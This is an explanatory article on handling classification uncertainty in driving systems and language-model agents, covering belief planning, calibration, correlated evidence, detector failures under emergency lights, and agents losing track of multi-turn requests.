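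A system that starts counting evidence again whenever the label changes may never identify the object, even if it always seems to be half a second from doing so. A belief that keeps the earlier evidence may become more certain even while the label alternates. In the five-label example, the alternation itself pointed to a person pushing a bicycle. At Tempe, the label was still changing after the last moment to brake within Uber's limits, so any plan that waited for a stable label would have waited too long.

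The most direct remedy is to add a branch for "still unclear", with a plan that is safe under every plausible hypothesis. A policy tree includes such branches automatically because it branches on what the system will observe, not on the true state. Another conflicting label is one of those possible observations, so the tree already contains a response to it.

Designers can also base the branching time on logs from ordinary driving, which could show how long the system usually takes to identify different road users. The average wouldn't be enough, because the dangerous encounters are those that take much longer than average. If identification took less than half a second in 95 percent of encounters and more than three seconds in the rest, a planner set to half a second would be wrong in that remaining 5 percent, which probably includes many of the hardest encounters. A longer assumed time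 makes the car brake earlier in all the easy encounters too, so it seems better to put the caution in the "still unclear" branch.

### The cost of computing a policy

Exact planning over beliefs quickly becomes impractical as plans get longer. The tiger puzzle has three actions and two observations, so a two-step policy tree contains three decisions, and there are 3³ = 27 possible trees. There are 2,187 three-step trees and more than 14 million four-step trees. Most trees are not the best choice for any belief. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five of the 27 two-step trees are useful. Building three-step trees from those five gives 3 × 5² = 75 candidates instead of 2,187.

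This kind of pruning is safe because it removes only plans that some other plan can always match or beat. But it doesn't make exact planning practical for a busy street. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that even POMDPs with a limited number of steps are PSPACE-complete, which makes an efficient exact method for all large problems unlikely.

Practical systems therefore use approximate methods. Offline methods calculate a policy for many beliefs in advance, while online methods search only from the current belief as the system runs. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) found that many of the best online searches match the quality of leading offline methods with a fraction of the computation. The most successful searches focus on future outcomes that are likely and whose long-term value is still uncertain.

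POMCPOW, the online method in the freeway study, builds its tree from simulations. Each simulation works roughly like this:

1. The planner draws one possible state from the belief, for example one in which the driver ahead is aggressive.
2. It chooses an action, favouring those that have done well in earlier simulations but still trying others.
3. It simulates the result and the next observation, and follows or creates the matching branch.
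4. It repeats this until it reaches the edge of the tree, where it makes a rough estimate of the remaining reward.
5. It uses the total to update the average value of each action along the way.

After 1,000 simulations, the freeway planner took the best action and started again from the updated belief. It limited the number of different observations it considered at each point, which let it search further ahead. Each branch held a set of weighted particles, so the simulated car remained uncertain in later steps. When Sunberg and Kochenderfer published the study, nobody had proved that POMCPOW always converges to the best policy.

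Sampling can also miss a rare hypothesis. If a person has a 0.1 percent chance of crossing, 1,000 independent samples will all miss that possibility about 37 percent of the time. The planner then ignores the hazard even though the belief still includes it. Similarly, a tracker can lose a hazard by pruning unlikely hypotheses without considering how harmful they would be. A planner can avoid the problem by sampling dangerous hypotheses more often and reducing the weight of those samples in the average to compensate.

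Another way to save computation is to simplify the belief. *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces* describes each belief with a bell curve, which takes only a few numbers. This made planning fast enough for a real two-wheeled balancing robot outdoors, where some hazards were too low for its laser scanner to detect. But, as in tracking, a single bell curve may leave out the alternatives that the planner needs.

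Contingency plans take less computation than policy trees because they branch only once. With three possible labels, a ten-step policy tree contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 label sequences, while a contingency plan for one object with two hypotheses needs two continuations. The number of continuations still grows in traffic, since five such objects have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of hypotheses. A planner can reduce this number by branching only on the objects whose labels would affect its next move.

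Some recent systems use parts of this approach without solving a full POMDP. For example, the expected planning gain in the 2026 system SIGMA is a limited form of the value of information. The planner in the 2026 nuPlan experiment replans repeatedly, but it can't act to resolve class uncertainty because it never receives class probabilities. Full belief planning is harder to use on real robots because every simulated step needs a model that predicts both the outcome and the sensor readings. For a changing label, that means predicting how the classifier's output would change if the car slowed down or viewed the object from a different angle.

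## When the probabilities mislead

A planner that uses a belief needs its probabilities to be roughly right. If the classifier is overconfident, repeats its errors, or doesn't have the true class on its list, the same formulas can make a system nearly certain of something false. How much this matters depends on the alternatives, which are to commit to the top label, in effect giving it a probability of 100 percent, or to reset the track.

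### Confident labels that keep switching

In Lyft's driving data, the classifier gave nearly all the probability to one label, even when that label changed. Ivanovic and colleagues measured the average entropy of its class probabilities as 0.00 for cars, 0.01 for pedestrians and 0.09 for bicycles, where an even split among the four classes would give 1.39. The probabilities therefore added little to the top label, and using all of them instead of the top label alone barely reduced the average error of their predictor, HAICU, from 0.44 metres to 0.43.

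A classifier is calibrated if the labels it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct about 80 percent of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (group's share of predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose 80 percent of a classifier's labels have an average confidence of 99 percent, but only 90 percent of them are correct. The other 20 percent have an average confidence of 70 percent, and 70 percent of them are correct. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.072, or 7.2 percent.

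A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model can be calibrated by giving every input the same base rate. On a road where 82 percent of objects are cars, a classifier could output "car, 82 percent" for everything and have no calibration error.

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. An engineer chooses T using labeled validation data. With two classes, this raises the odds to the power 1/T, so at T = 2 a confidence of 99 percent (99 to one) becomes 91 percent (about 10 to one). Temperature scaling doesn't change which label ranks first, so it can't stop the switching. But when the label switches from cyclist to pedestrian at 91 percent confidence, cyclist still has a probability of 9 percent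 instead of 1 percent, which may be enough to change the plan.

Temperature scaling works well when new data resembles the data used for calibration. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it reduced one network's calibration error on a standard set of small photographs from 4.2 to 1.1 percent. But good calibration often doesn't carry over to different data. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a calibration error of 1.5 percent for a digit classifier on the kinds of images used to calibrate it, and 16.2 percent on a different collection of digits.

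Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. Under fairly heavy cloud, the models trained on satellite and aerial pictures had a calibration error of 40.0 percent before temperature scaling and 40.3 percent after it, because the temperature had been fitted on clear images. Letting the models decline to answer when they were least confident stopped helping as conditions worsened, since many of their wrong answers were also confident. Another method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

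Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, ran a similar test for driving. They trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset.

| Detector | Calibration error, clear day | Calibration error, night | Loss of detection accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6% | 1.4% | 58% |
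| YOLOv8m | 2.0% | 1.4% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 2.1% | 1.4% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2% | 25.6% | 50% |
| DETR | 43.8% | 57.9% | 63% |

The three YOLO detectors stayed well calibrated at night while losing more than half their accuracy. This is possible because calibration error is measured only on the objects a detector reports. YOLOv8n found 45 percent of people in clear daylight and 25 percent at night, and the people it missed don't affect its calibration score. Faster R-CNN and DETR were already badly calibrated in clear weather, so the choice of detector mattered more here than the conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that confidence thresholds chosen on familiar data don't guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions.

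Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison of remedies in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models for eight tasks, including medical scans and wildlife photographs, and tested them under real changes such as a new scanner or location. Temperature scaling held up better when the data used to choose T also included unrelated photographs of textures, about one for every ten original images, but this often worsened calibration in familiar conditions. Averaging several models' predictions also helped. In new conditions, it worked best when each model was temperature-scaled separately before averaging, though adding the texture photographs then often made calibration worse.

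A tracker can also ignore the stated confidence and use the classifier's measured error rates. Suppose a classifier alternates between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" with 99 percent confidence each time. If the system treats those figures as evidence, each pair of labels cancels out, and a 50 percent initial probability of a cyclist swings between 50 and 99 percent. With the error rates from the earlier Bayes' rule example, a "cyclist" label multiplies the odds of a cyclist by seven, while a "pedestrian" label only divides them by three. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds by 7 / 3, and four pairs raise the probability from 50 to 97 percent. This assumes that errors are independent, and the error rates may change at night or in fog.

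Overconfidence can do more harm once a system combines several sources. In *Language as a Sensor*, Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot looking for an object after hearing a sentence such as "I left my backpack on the table". The system turns the sentence into probabilities over locations and combines them with camera data. When a general-purpose language model estimated the location, its squared errors averaged 24 times what its stated uncertainty implied. Rescaling the uncertainty reduced this ratio to 1.4, but only to about three in unfamiliar rooms.

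The table gives their results for 44 simulated searches in which the camera eventually saw the object. Information gain measures how much better the belief is than spreading probability evenly over the whole space, and is negative if the belief is worse.

| Source combined with the camera | Average information gain | Average probability on the true location | Searches that ended with almost no probability there |
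|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.60 | 0.6% | 80% |
| Language model, whole task | −6.22 | 9.5% | 52% |
| Language model, one candidate at a time | −1.85 | 13.0% | 39% |
| Vision-language model | −2.26 | 4.6% | 50% |
| Purpose-built, calibrated model | 3.77 | 22.3% | 5% |

Naveen and colleagues conclude that the robot would have been better off ignoring the language than using any of the three overconfident models. This holds when the measure is information gain, which heavily penalises a belief that puts almost no probability on the truth. By the other two measures, using even the overconfident models was better than ignoring the language. The average may matter more for a robot that can search again, but information gain seems the better guide for a car, because a planner may ignore a hazard that the belief has almost ruled out.

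Overconfidence therefore removes much of a belief's advantage over committing to the top label, but it rarely makes the belief worse than committing, because committing is the extreme case of overconfidence. The main exception is when false certainty has built up so much that the belief changes later than the latest label does after a real change. Keeping the track is still better than resetting it, because past positions remain useful even if the classifier is badly calibrated.

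### One mistake counted many times

Suppose each of five frames favours "pedestrian" over "cyclist" by two to one, and both were equally likely beforehand. If the errors are independent, the combined odds are 2⁵ = 32 to one, or a 97 percent chance of a pedestrian. If the five frames are effectively copies of one image, the odds are still two to one, or 67 percent. In that case, a system that assumes independence gives the cyclist a 3 percent chance instead of the correct 33 percent.

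Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) note in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* that a stationary robot facing an unchanging scene should learn almost nothing after a few images. Yet *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey of systems that build labeled maps, describes Bayesian updating over independent observations as a standard way to combine labels from different frames.

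A simple correction is to discount each frame after the first by raising its likelihood ratio to a power w between 0 and 1. In the example, the combined odds become

2 × (2ʷ)⁴ = 2¹⁺⁴ʷ.

With w = 0, the frames count as copies, and with w = 1 they count as independent. With w = 0.25, the odds are four to one, or 80 percent. An engineer can choose w from driving logs. If the label is correct 80 percent of the time after five matching frames of this kind, 0.25 is about right. This calibrates the accumulated belief, which the planner uses, instead of the confidence in a single frame.

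The discount can also depend on how much the view has changed. Velez and colleagues built a robot that looks for objects such as doors, and in their simpler model each new detection multiplies the probability of a door by

α × P(detection | door) / P(detection) + (1 − α).

α is 0 if the robot hasn't moved since its nearest earlier observation, and rises steadily to 1 at a distance of 3 metres. Suppose the robot is 67 percent sure that it has found a door, and another detection favours a door by two to one. If the robot has moved 30 centimetres, the probability rises to 68 percent. If it has moved at least 3 metres, the probability rises to 80 percent.

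Distance travelled would not be enough to judge whether a car's detections are independent. A car approaching a cyclist head-on at 20 m/s covers 3 metres in 0.15 seconds, but its view of the cyclist hardly changes. A second version of the model would suit a car better because it learns from data how quickly detections become independent as the distance and viewing angle change. The robot's planner also uses these estimates to decide whether a detour to a new viewpoint is worthwhile.

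Combining frames can also count the training data's class frequencies repeatedly, because each of the classifier's outputs already reflects them. Suppose 90 percent of the training objects were cars, and a frame is so blurred that the classifier outputs only the base rate, "car, 90 percent". Multiplying the odds from five such frames gives 9⁵, or about 59,000 to one, in favour of a car, although the frames contain no evidence. To avoid this, a system can divide each frame's odds by the base-rate odds, here nine to one, before combining them. *Calibrated Probabilistic Obstruction Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Grasping in Clutter* (2026) uses a similar correction to combine two sources of evidence for a robot arm. Jamwal prevents another kind of repetition in the drone maps by averaging all the pixels from one frame that fall in the same voxel, so each frame counts only once.

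Calibrating each source separately doesn't solve the problem. *Representation Before Weighting* (2026) combined two models that label 3D scenes. Calibration reduced their errors from 29 and 43 percent to 1.5 and 0.7 percent, but weighting the models by their calibrated confidence gave a slightly lower score than simply averaging them (34.5 against 34.9). According to the paper, the result also depends on which classes each model recognizes and how their errors are related.

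Repeated evidence can raise or lower confidence without improving accuracy. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026) added two highly correlated views to a small artificial dataset with three classes. For one class, confidence rose by 5.6 percent while accuracy fell slightly. For another, confidence fell by 11.2 percent and accuracy by 4.3 percent, because the repeated views outweighed more useful ones. A method that discounts repeated evidence kept all these changes to about 1.2 percent.

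This is the failure that can make a naive belief clearly worse than using only the latest frame. If all five frames are copies, the last one alone gives the correct odds of two to one. A suitably discounted belief gives the same odds and can still combine frames that really differ.

### When the true class isn't on the list

A belief assigns probabilities only to the explanations it contains. Naveen and colleagues' system still worked with 60 percent of the objects removed from its map, as long as the table mentioned in the sentence remained. If that table was missing, none of the system's hypotheses was correct. The system also assigned no probability to places outside the mapped area.

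An "unknown" hypothesis can take some of the probability, but it requires an assumption about how likely an unknown object is to receive each label. The simplest is that every label is equally likely. If this hypothesis replaces "person pushing a bicycle" in the five-label example, with the same starting probability of 5 percent, its probability is 66 percent after the last label. With a starting probability of 1 percent, it reaches 27 percent.

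This works because the labels keep changing. Suppose instead that the classifier labels someone on a kick scooter "pedestrian" in every frame. With three possible labels, the probability of that label is one third under the "unknown" hypothesis and 0.9 under the "pedestrian" hypothesis. Each frame multiplies the odds of "pedestrian" over "unknown" by 2.7, and the belief settles on the wrong class.

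Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognize unfamiliar objects without relying on their labels. Many detectors use the features that a neural network computes before it assigns a class. They measure how far an object's features are from the average for each known class, or from the most similar training example. Lehmann and colleagues consider such signals more promising than confidence, which failed in their tests, but note that nobody has yet shown whether the signals improve calibration.

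Even a good detector raises many false alarms if unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90 percent of these and 5 percent of ordinary objects. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged objects are then unfamiliar. A flag should therefore probably increase the weight of "unknown" or make the car slow gently, not brake hard. The system could also check for observations that fit none of its hypotheses well, since Bayes' rule hides a poor fit by making the probabilities add up to one. Naveen and colleagues suggest a similar check for persistent disagreement between what a person said and what the camera sees.

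Conformal prediction takes a different approach and gives a set of possible classes instead of one label. For a target of 90 percent, a simple version works as follows:

1. The system runs its classifier on 999 objects of known class and records the probability it gives to each object's true class.
2. It finds the highest cutoff that at least 900 of those probabilities reach.
3. For a new object, it outputs every class whose probability reaches the cutoff.

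If the cutoff is 0.3, the probabilities "cyclist 0.55, pedestrian 0.40, car 0.05" give the set {cyclist, pedestrian}. The planner can look for an action that is acceptable for both. The set will contain the true class at least 90 percent of the time, even if the classifier is badly calibrated, as long as the new objects come from the same conditions as the first 999.

The 90 percent target is an average over all objects, so it doesn't apply to each class separately. If 4 percent of objects are pedestrians, the sets could leave out "pedestrian" for every one of them and still reach the target by covering 94 percent of everything else. The sets also can't contain a class that isn't on the classifier's list. Fog or a new city can also break the guarantee, because it holds only while conditions stay the same.

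The guarantee is weakest for one object over time. Suppose a car computes a set in each of ten frames. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten sets contain the true class is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If errors repeat completely, all ten sets contain the true class for 90 percent of objects, and none do for the other 10 percent. Both cases meet the 90 percent target in each frame. A system that kept only the classes found in every set would usually lose the true one in the first case. In the second, no way of combining the sets would recover the true class for the 10 percent of objects whose sets all miss it. Conformal sets for 3D coordinates can also grow so large that they carry almost no information, as Naveen and colleagues note.

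If the true class is not among the classifier's labels, keeping probabilities over the classes is little better than committing to the top label, and can be worse if more frames only make those probabilities more certain. Tracking the object is still worthwhile, and checks that don't depend on the label are most valuable here.

### Flashing lights

Conditions outside the car can also make a detector unstable. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated emergency-vehicle lights after 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They mounted flashing lights on ordinary cars and filmed them with the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3's. They ran four widely used object detectors on the footage.

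In a recording from the Tesla's camera, the detectors recognized the car with more than 90 percent confidence while the lights were off. With the lights on, three of them repeatedly dropped below 40 percent. In one pair of frames, a detector's confidence was 98 percent with the lights off and 3 percent with them on. In another recording, confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, matching the flashing rate that a separate light sensor measured.

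The effect varied with the lights and the surroundings. With a set of red and blue lights, Faster R-CNN's confidence was below 40 percent in a fifth of the frames. With a blue set, it stayed above 90 percent in about nine frames out of ten. The effect was strongest in the dark, where Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 59 percent, compared with 95 percent in bright daylight. The car could disappear from the detector's output whenever confidence fell below the reporting threshold, much as the pedestrian in San Francisco intermittently did, but its label didn't switch to another class in these tests.

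Feldman and colleagues then added three common trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, to Faster R-CNN. None compensated for the lost detections, and the confidence scores fluctuated as they had without a tracker. The test used one recording and one detector. It compared confidence scores, so it doesn't show how long each tracker lost the car's position or whether it assigned the car a new identity.

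A filter that keeps a probability of existence could do better, but only if it allows for repeated errors. The camera in the tracker test recorded 24 frames a second, so each flash cycle lasted about 18 frames. Suppose the detector normally detects 90 percent of cars but misses this one for six frames in a row, and the filter starts with a 99 percent probability that the car exists. If the filter treats the misses as independent, it multiplies the odds by 0.1 six times, which leaves about one chance in 10,000 that the car exists. If it treats them as a single event, the probability is still 91 percent. The filter could also assume a lower detection rate whenever flashing lights are detected.

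Feldman and colleagues' remedy, Caracetamol, removes flare from the image and passes the result to a detector retrained on pictures with artificial emergency lights. The original detector runs alongside the retrained one. With YOLOv3, Caracetamol raised average confidence from 50 to 71 percent and the lowest confidence from 18 to 59 percent, and added about 5 milliseconds of processing per frame. With another detector, SSD, average confidence rose less, from 49 to 56 percent. But confidence can rise without accuracy rising, and these figures don't measure how often the retrained detector reports a car that isn't there.

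The study doesn't explain the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors or to its recordings of the crashes, and driver distraction was a primary cause. They reported their findings to NHTSA, which replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

They also warn that someone could use such lights deliberately. An attacker who can make detections appear or disappear may be able to exploit a tracker's rules for starting, matching and deleting tracks. Error rates from ordinary driving are a poor guide to such attacks, because the attacker chooses when the errors occur. It is still safer for the system to remember a car it has just detected than to forget it at each flash, but an attacker could also create a false object for the system to remember. An independent sensor can help check whether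 a remembered object is real, but only if it can detect objects of that kind. Feldman and colleagues say that investigators should also find out why the Teslas' radar didn't detect the parked emergency vehicles.

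## Competing interpretations in language-model systems

Systems built from language models also work in stages. A language-model agent reads a request, takes actions such as searching files or running code, and reads the results before it acts again. One of its first outputs often serves as a label, such as a reading of what the user wants, a diagnosis of a software fault, or a decision to route a customer's message to billing instead of technical support. If that label is wrong, every later step starts from the mistake.

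Keeping several explanations under consideration is harder in a language-model system than in a tracker. A request can have readings that nobody listed in advance, and an agent usually writes down only one of them, without a probability. The history is also text, so if an agent investigating a failed test writes "the date parser is broken" in its notes, the model reads that guess alongside the error message at the next step and may treat both as facts.

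### Answering too early

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a request arrives in pieces. They split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems, into short statements called shards. One maths problem starts with the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later shards give the number of snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn.

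The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. Average performance was 39 percent lower than with the original instruction. When the models received all the shards in one message, average performance was only about 5 percent lower, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

The models mainly became less consistent. For each instruction, a model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by an average of 16 percent, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

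Answering too early seems to be part of the cause. In the code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Problems that invite an early answer may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that answering early caused the failures. But even the correct programs written over several turns were 27 percent longer than those written from full instructions, and Laban and colleagues think the models were building on earlier attempts without removing wrong assumptions.

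They also tried repeating the user's information, using two models and four of the tasks.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One shard per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new shard per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One shard per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

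In the last row, the final message contained every shard, yet the models scored 14 to 18 points lower than when they received the same shards in a new conversation. The main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that summary. This reset keeps the user's information and discards the model's guesses. Uber's software at Tempe did the reverse when it dropped measured positions and acted on the newest label.

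The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), adds that warning models in advance about incomplete requests improved performance by only about 1 percent. It describes the study as a stress test rather than a measurement of natural dialogue.

Researchers disagree about why performance drops in multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to models misunderstanding the user's intent rather than lacking ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to behave in a multi-turn conversation as they would if given the full instruction at once. The models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-turn performance, which suggests that training can largely correct the problem.

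### Tests of newer models

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found that the average accuracy loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models in more varied conversations. In each one, the simulated user twice added a missing detail, twice revised an earlier one and twice switched to a related task. The table compares accuracy on the complete request with accuracy at the end of such a conversation.

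| Model | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0% → 82.0% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |

GPT 5.1 often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by looking through files, so its score of zero doesn't mean that it misread every request. GPT 5.5's six-point drop amounts to only three of the 50 software tasks.

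GPT 5.5 did worse in maths when the user switched tasks than when the user only added or revised details. It scored 87.5 percent after two switches, compared with 96.0 percent after two added details and 97.0 percent after two revisions. In the database task, restating the user's full current request at every turn raised its score after switches from 65 to 75 percent. It scored 80 percent on complete requests, so losing track of the request explains only part of the loss.

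*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) extended the original test to systems that search a collection of documents before answering. Across ten models and 1.5 million simulated conversations, answer quality fell by 11.7 percent when the search used all the user's messages and by 16.3 percent when it used only the latest one. For some search methods, repeating earlier information nearly closed the gap.

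*ToolTurns* (2026) tested agents on a series of related requests. Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7 percent on the first request to 68.6 percent on the second follow-up, but according to the study, its scoring method does not isolate the effect of the conversation. Each of these tests uses different tasks, so their results don't form a trend. Developers have also released stronger models since then.

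### Passing uncertainty from step to step

Once an agent has written down a guess, its later steps can look certain. Suppose a model reads a request as "archive" in seven out of ten samples and as "delete" in the other three. It writes down "archive", and every sample of the next step then agrees on how to archive, so uncertainty measured at that step alone would be zero.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, add the uncertainty that a step inherits from earlier decisions. If yₜ is the decision at step t, its total uncertainty is

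H(yₜ | all earlier decisions) + Σᵢ I(yₜ; yᵢ | the decisions between them).

H is entropy, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one decision reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.61, the entropy of a 70–30 split. Calculating this exactly would mean exploring every possible sequence of decisions, so UProp estimates it as follows:

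1. At each step, it samples several possible decisions from the model.
2. It picks one at random according to their probabilities, carries it out and continues until the task ends.
3. It measures how much the samples at each step differ.
4. It adds an inherited amount for each earlier step, which is larger if the chosen decision differed in meaning from the other samples there.
5. It adjusts the total for the number of steps and averages over several runs.

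Duan and colleagues tested UProp on operating-system tasks and multi-step questions. It beat methods designed for single steps by 2.3 to 11 percent on AUROC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher uncertainty score than a successful one. UProp can flag a run that someone should check, but it doesn't choose a safer action, and sampling every step several times takes a lot of compute.

A less resource-intensive option is to have the agent write a probability and a reason in a fixed field that the next step reads. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) takes this approach but describes it as only resembling Bayesian updating, because the model writes a new probability without calculating any likelihood.

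### Keeping a list of weighted hypotheses

An agent can also carry the alternatives themselves from step to step. Suppose a household robot is looking for a laptop. It has checked the dresser, and the bed, drawer and shelf remain. If it keeps only a short written summary, it may forget the dresser or settle on one location too soon. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, store the shared evidence once and each hypothesis separately. After each action, the system does the following:

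1. It calculates how probable the observed result was under each hypothesis.
2. It gives each hypothesis a score, the logarithm of that probability minus the average over all hypotheses.
3. It adds the action and result to the shared evidence, and revises each hypothesis using its score.
4. It recalculates the weights so that they sum to one.
5. It passes every hypothesis separately, with its weight, to the model that chooses the next action.

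The last step avoids the kind of averaging that placed both people at the middle of the van. The table shows the share of tasks completed in two simulated environments. LAMB is built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| System | Household tasks | Science tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LAMB | 92.5% | 83.5% |
| PABU, which keeps a written record of progress | 86.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with the full history, trained on the tasks | 62.5% | 40.5% |
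| Gemini-3-Flash with the full history, not trained on them | 97.5% | 72.5% |

A stronger general model without an explicit list of hypotheses still did better on the household tasks. The comparison with PABU also doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping several hypotheses, because LAMB stores its memory differently and learned from the simulator's record of the true state. LAMB's hypotheses are lists of numbers, so an engineer can't read them. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) describes a more readable version, in which an agent lists three to five possible intentions of its conversation partner and reweights them with Bayes' rule after each message.

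### Asking when the answer would change the action

An agent that is unsure what a user means can ask, but agents often don't. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one study in which ten models asked too few clarifying questions, especially in longer dialogues, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

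1. A language model proposes several readings of the request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. It proposes actions and scores each one under every reading. The best weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. It proposes questions, simulates the user's answers, updates the weights after each answer and finds the value of the best action then.
4. It asks the best question if the average value after the answer, minus the cost of asking and answering, is higher than the value of acting now.

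This is the value of information from belief planning, calculated one question ahead. In simulated cooking tasks, each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the hidden preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 percent.

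In a separate question-answering test with GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think generally made them ask fewer questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated the users in both tests, and real people may give vaguer answers or lose patience sooner.

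### Archive or delete?

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up the old records", and the agent is 70 percent sure this means archiving them and 30 percent sure it means deleting them. The records come in five batches. Wrongly deleting a batch carries a loss of 200, because nobody can recover it, and wrongly archiving one carries a loss of 10, because the company keeps personal data it should have erased. These figures are invented.

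An agent that acts on the most likely reading archives everything. An agent that reinterprets the request for each batch may choose differently each time, because language models sample their output. If it chooses "delete" 30 percent of the time, independently for each batch, the chance that it archives all five batches is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. A third agent moves the records to a holding area from which it can restore them, then asks the user what to do next. The move and the question cost 2 in total.

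| Policy | Cost if the user meant archive | Cost if the user meant delete | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the top reading | 0 | 50 | 15 |
| Start afresh for each batch | 300 | 35 | 220.5 |
| Take a reversible step and ask | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Acting on the top reading does fairly well here only because that reading is the less harmful one. If the probabilities were reversed, the agent would delete everything, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 1,000 = 300, while the loss from the reversible step would still be 2. The reversible step is also better than archiving immediately whenever the chance that the user meant "delete" is above 2 / 50, or 4 percent, so the agent doesn't need an accurate probability. But if the loss from wrongly archiving all the records were only 5, archiving without asking would have an expected loss of 1.5 at the original 30 percent chance of "delete". That is less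 than 2, so the agent shouldn't ask.

The agent should write in its notes that it has moved the records and is waiting for an answer. If it writes "the user asked to archive the records", a later step may finish the job without checking. The move must also remain reversible. If the holding area empties automatically after 30 days, the records will be deleted even if the user never answered.

### Where the comparison with tracking breaks down

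An engineer can tabulate how often a classifier mistakes cyclists for pedestrians, but no similar table exists for every possible request to a language model. REVOIR uses a language model to rate how well each interpretation fits, partly because the model's own text probabilities can change with typos or sentence length. Repeated samples from one model can reveal uncertainty, but they can also share a mistake, as repeated camera frames can.

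A user's intention can also change more freely than an object's class. A cyclist may dismount but won't become a truck, whereas a user can switch to a different task in one sentence. Earlier evidence may then mislead the agent, so it needs to know which details still apply. However, an agent often has more time than a car and can wait for the user's answer before doing anything permanent.

There is less evidence for the remedies than for the problem. Several groups have found losses in multi-turn conversations, mostly with simulated users. The results for UProp, LAMB and REVOIR each come from a single paper by the system's developers. None of these studies measures what happens after a wrong routing decision, or compares the three policies in the archive example on a working system.

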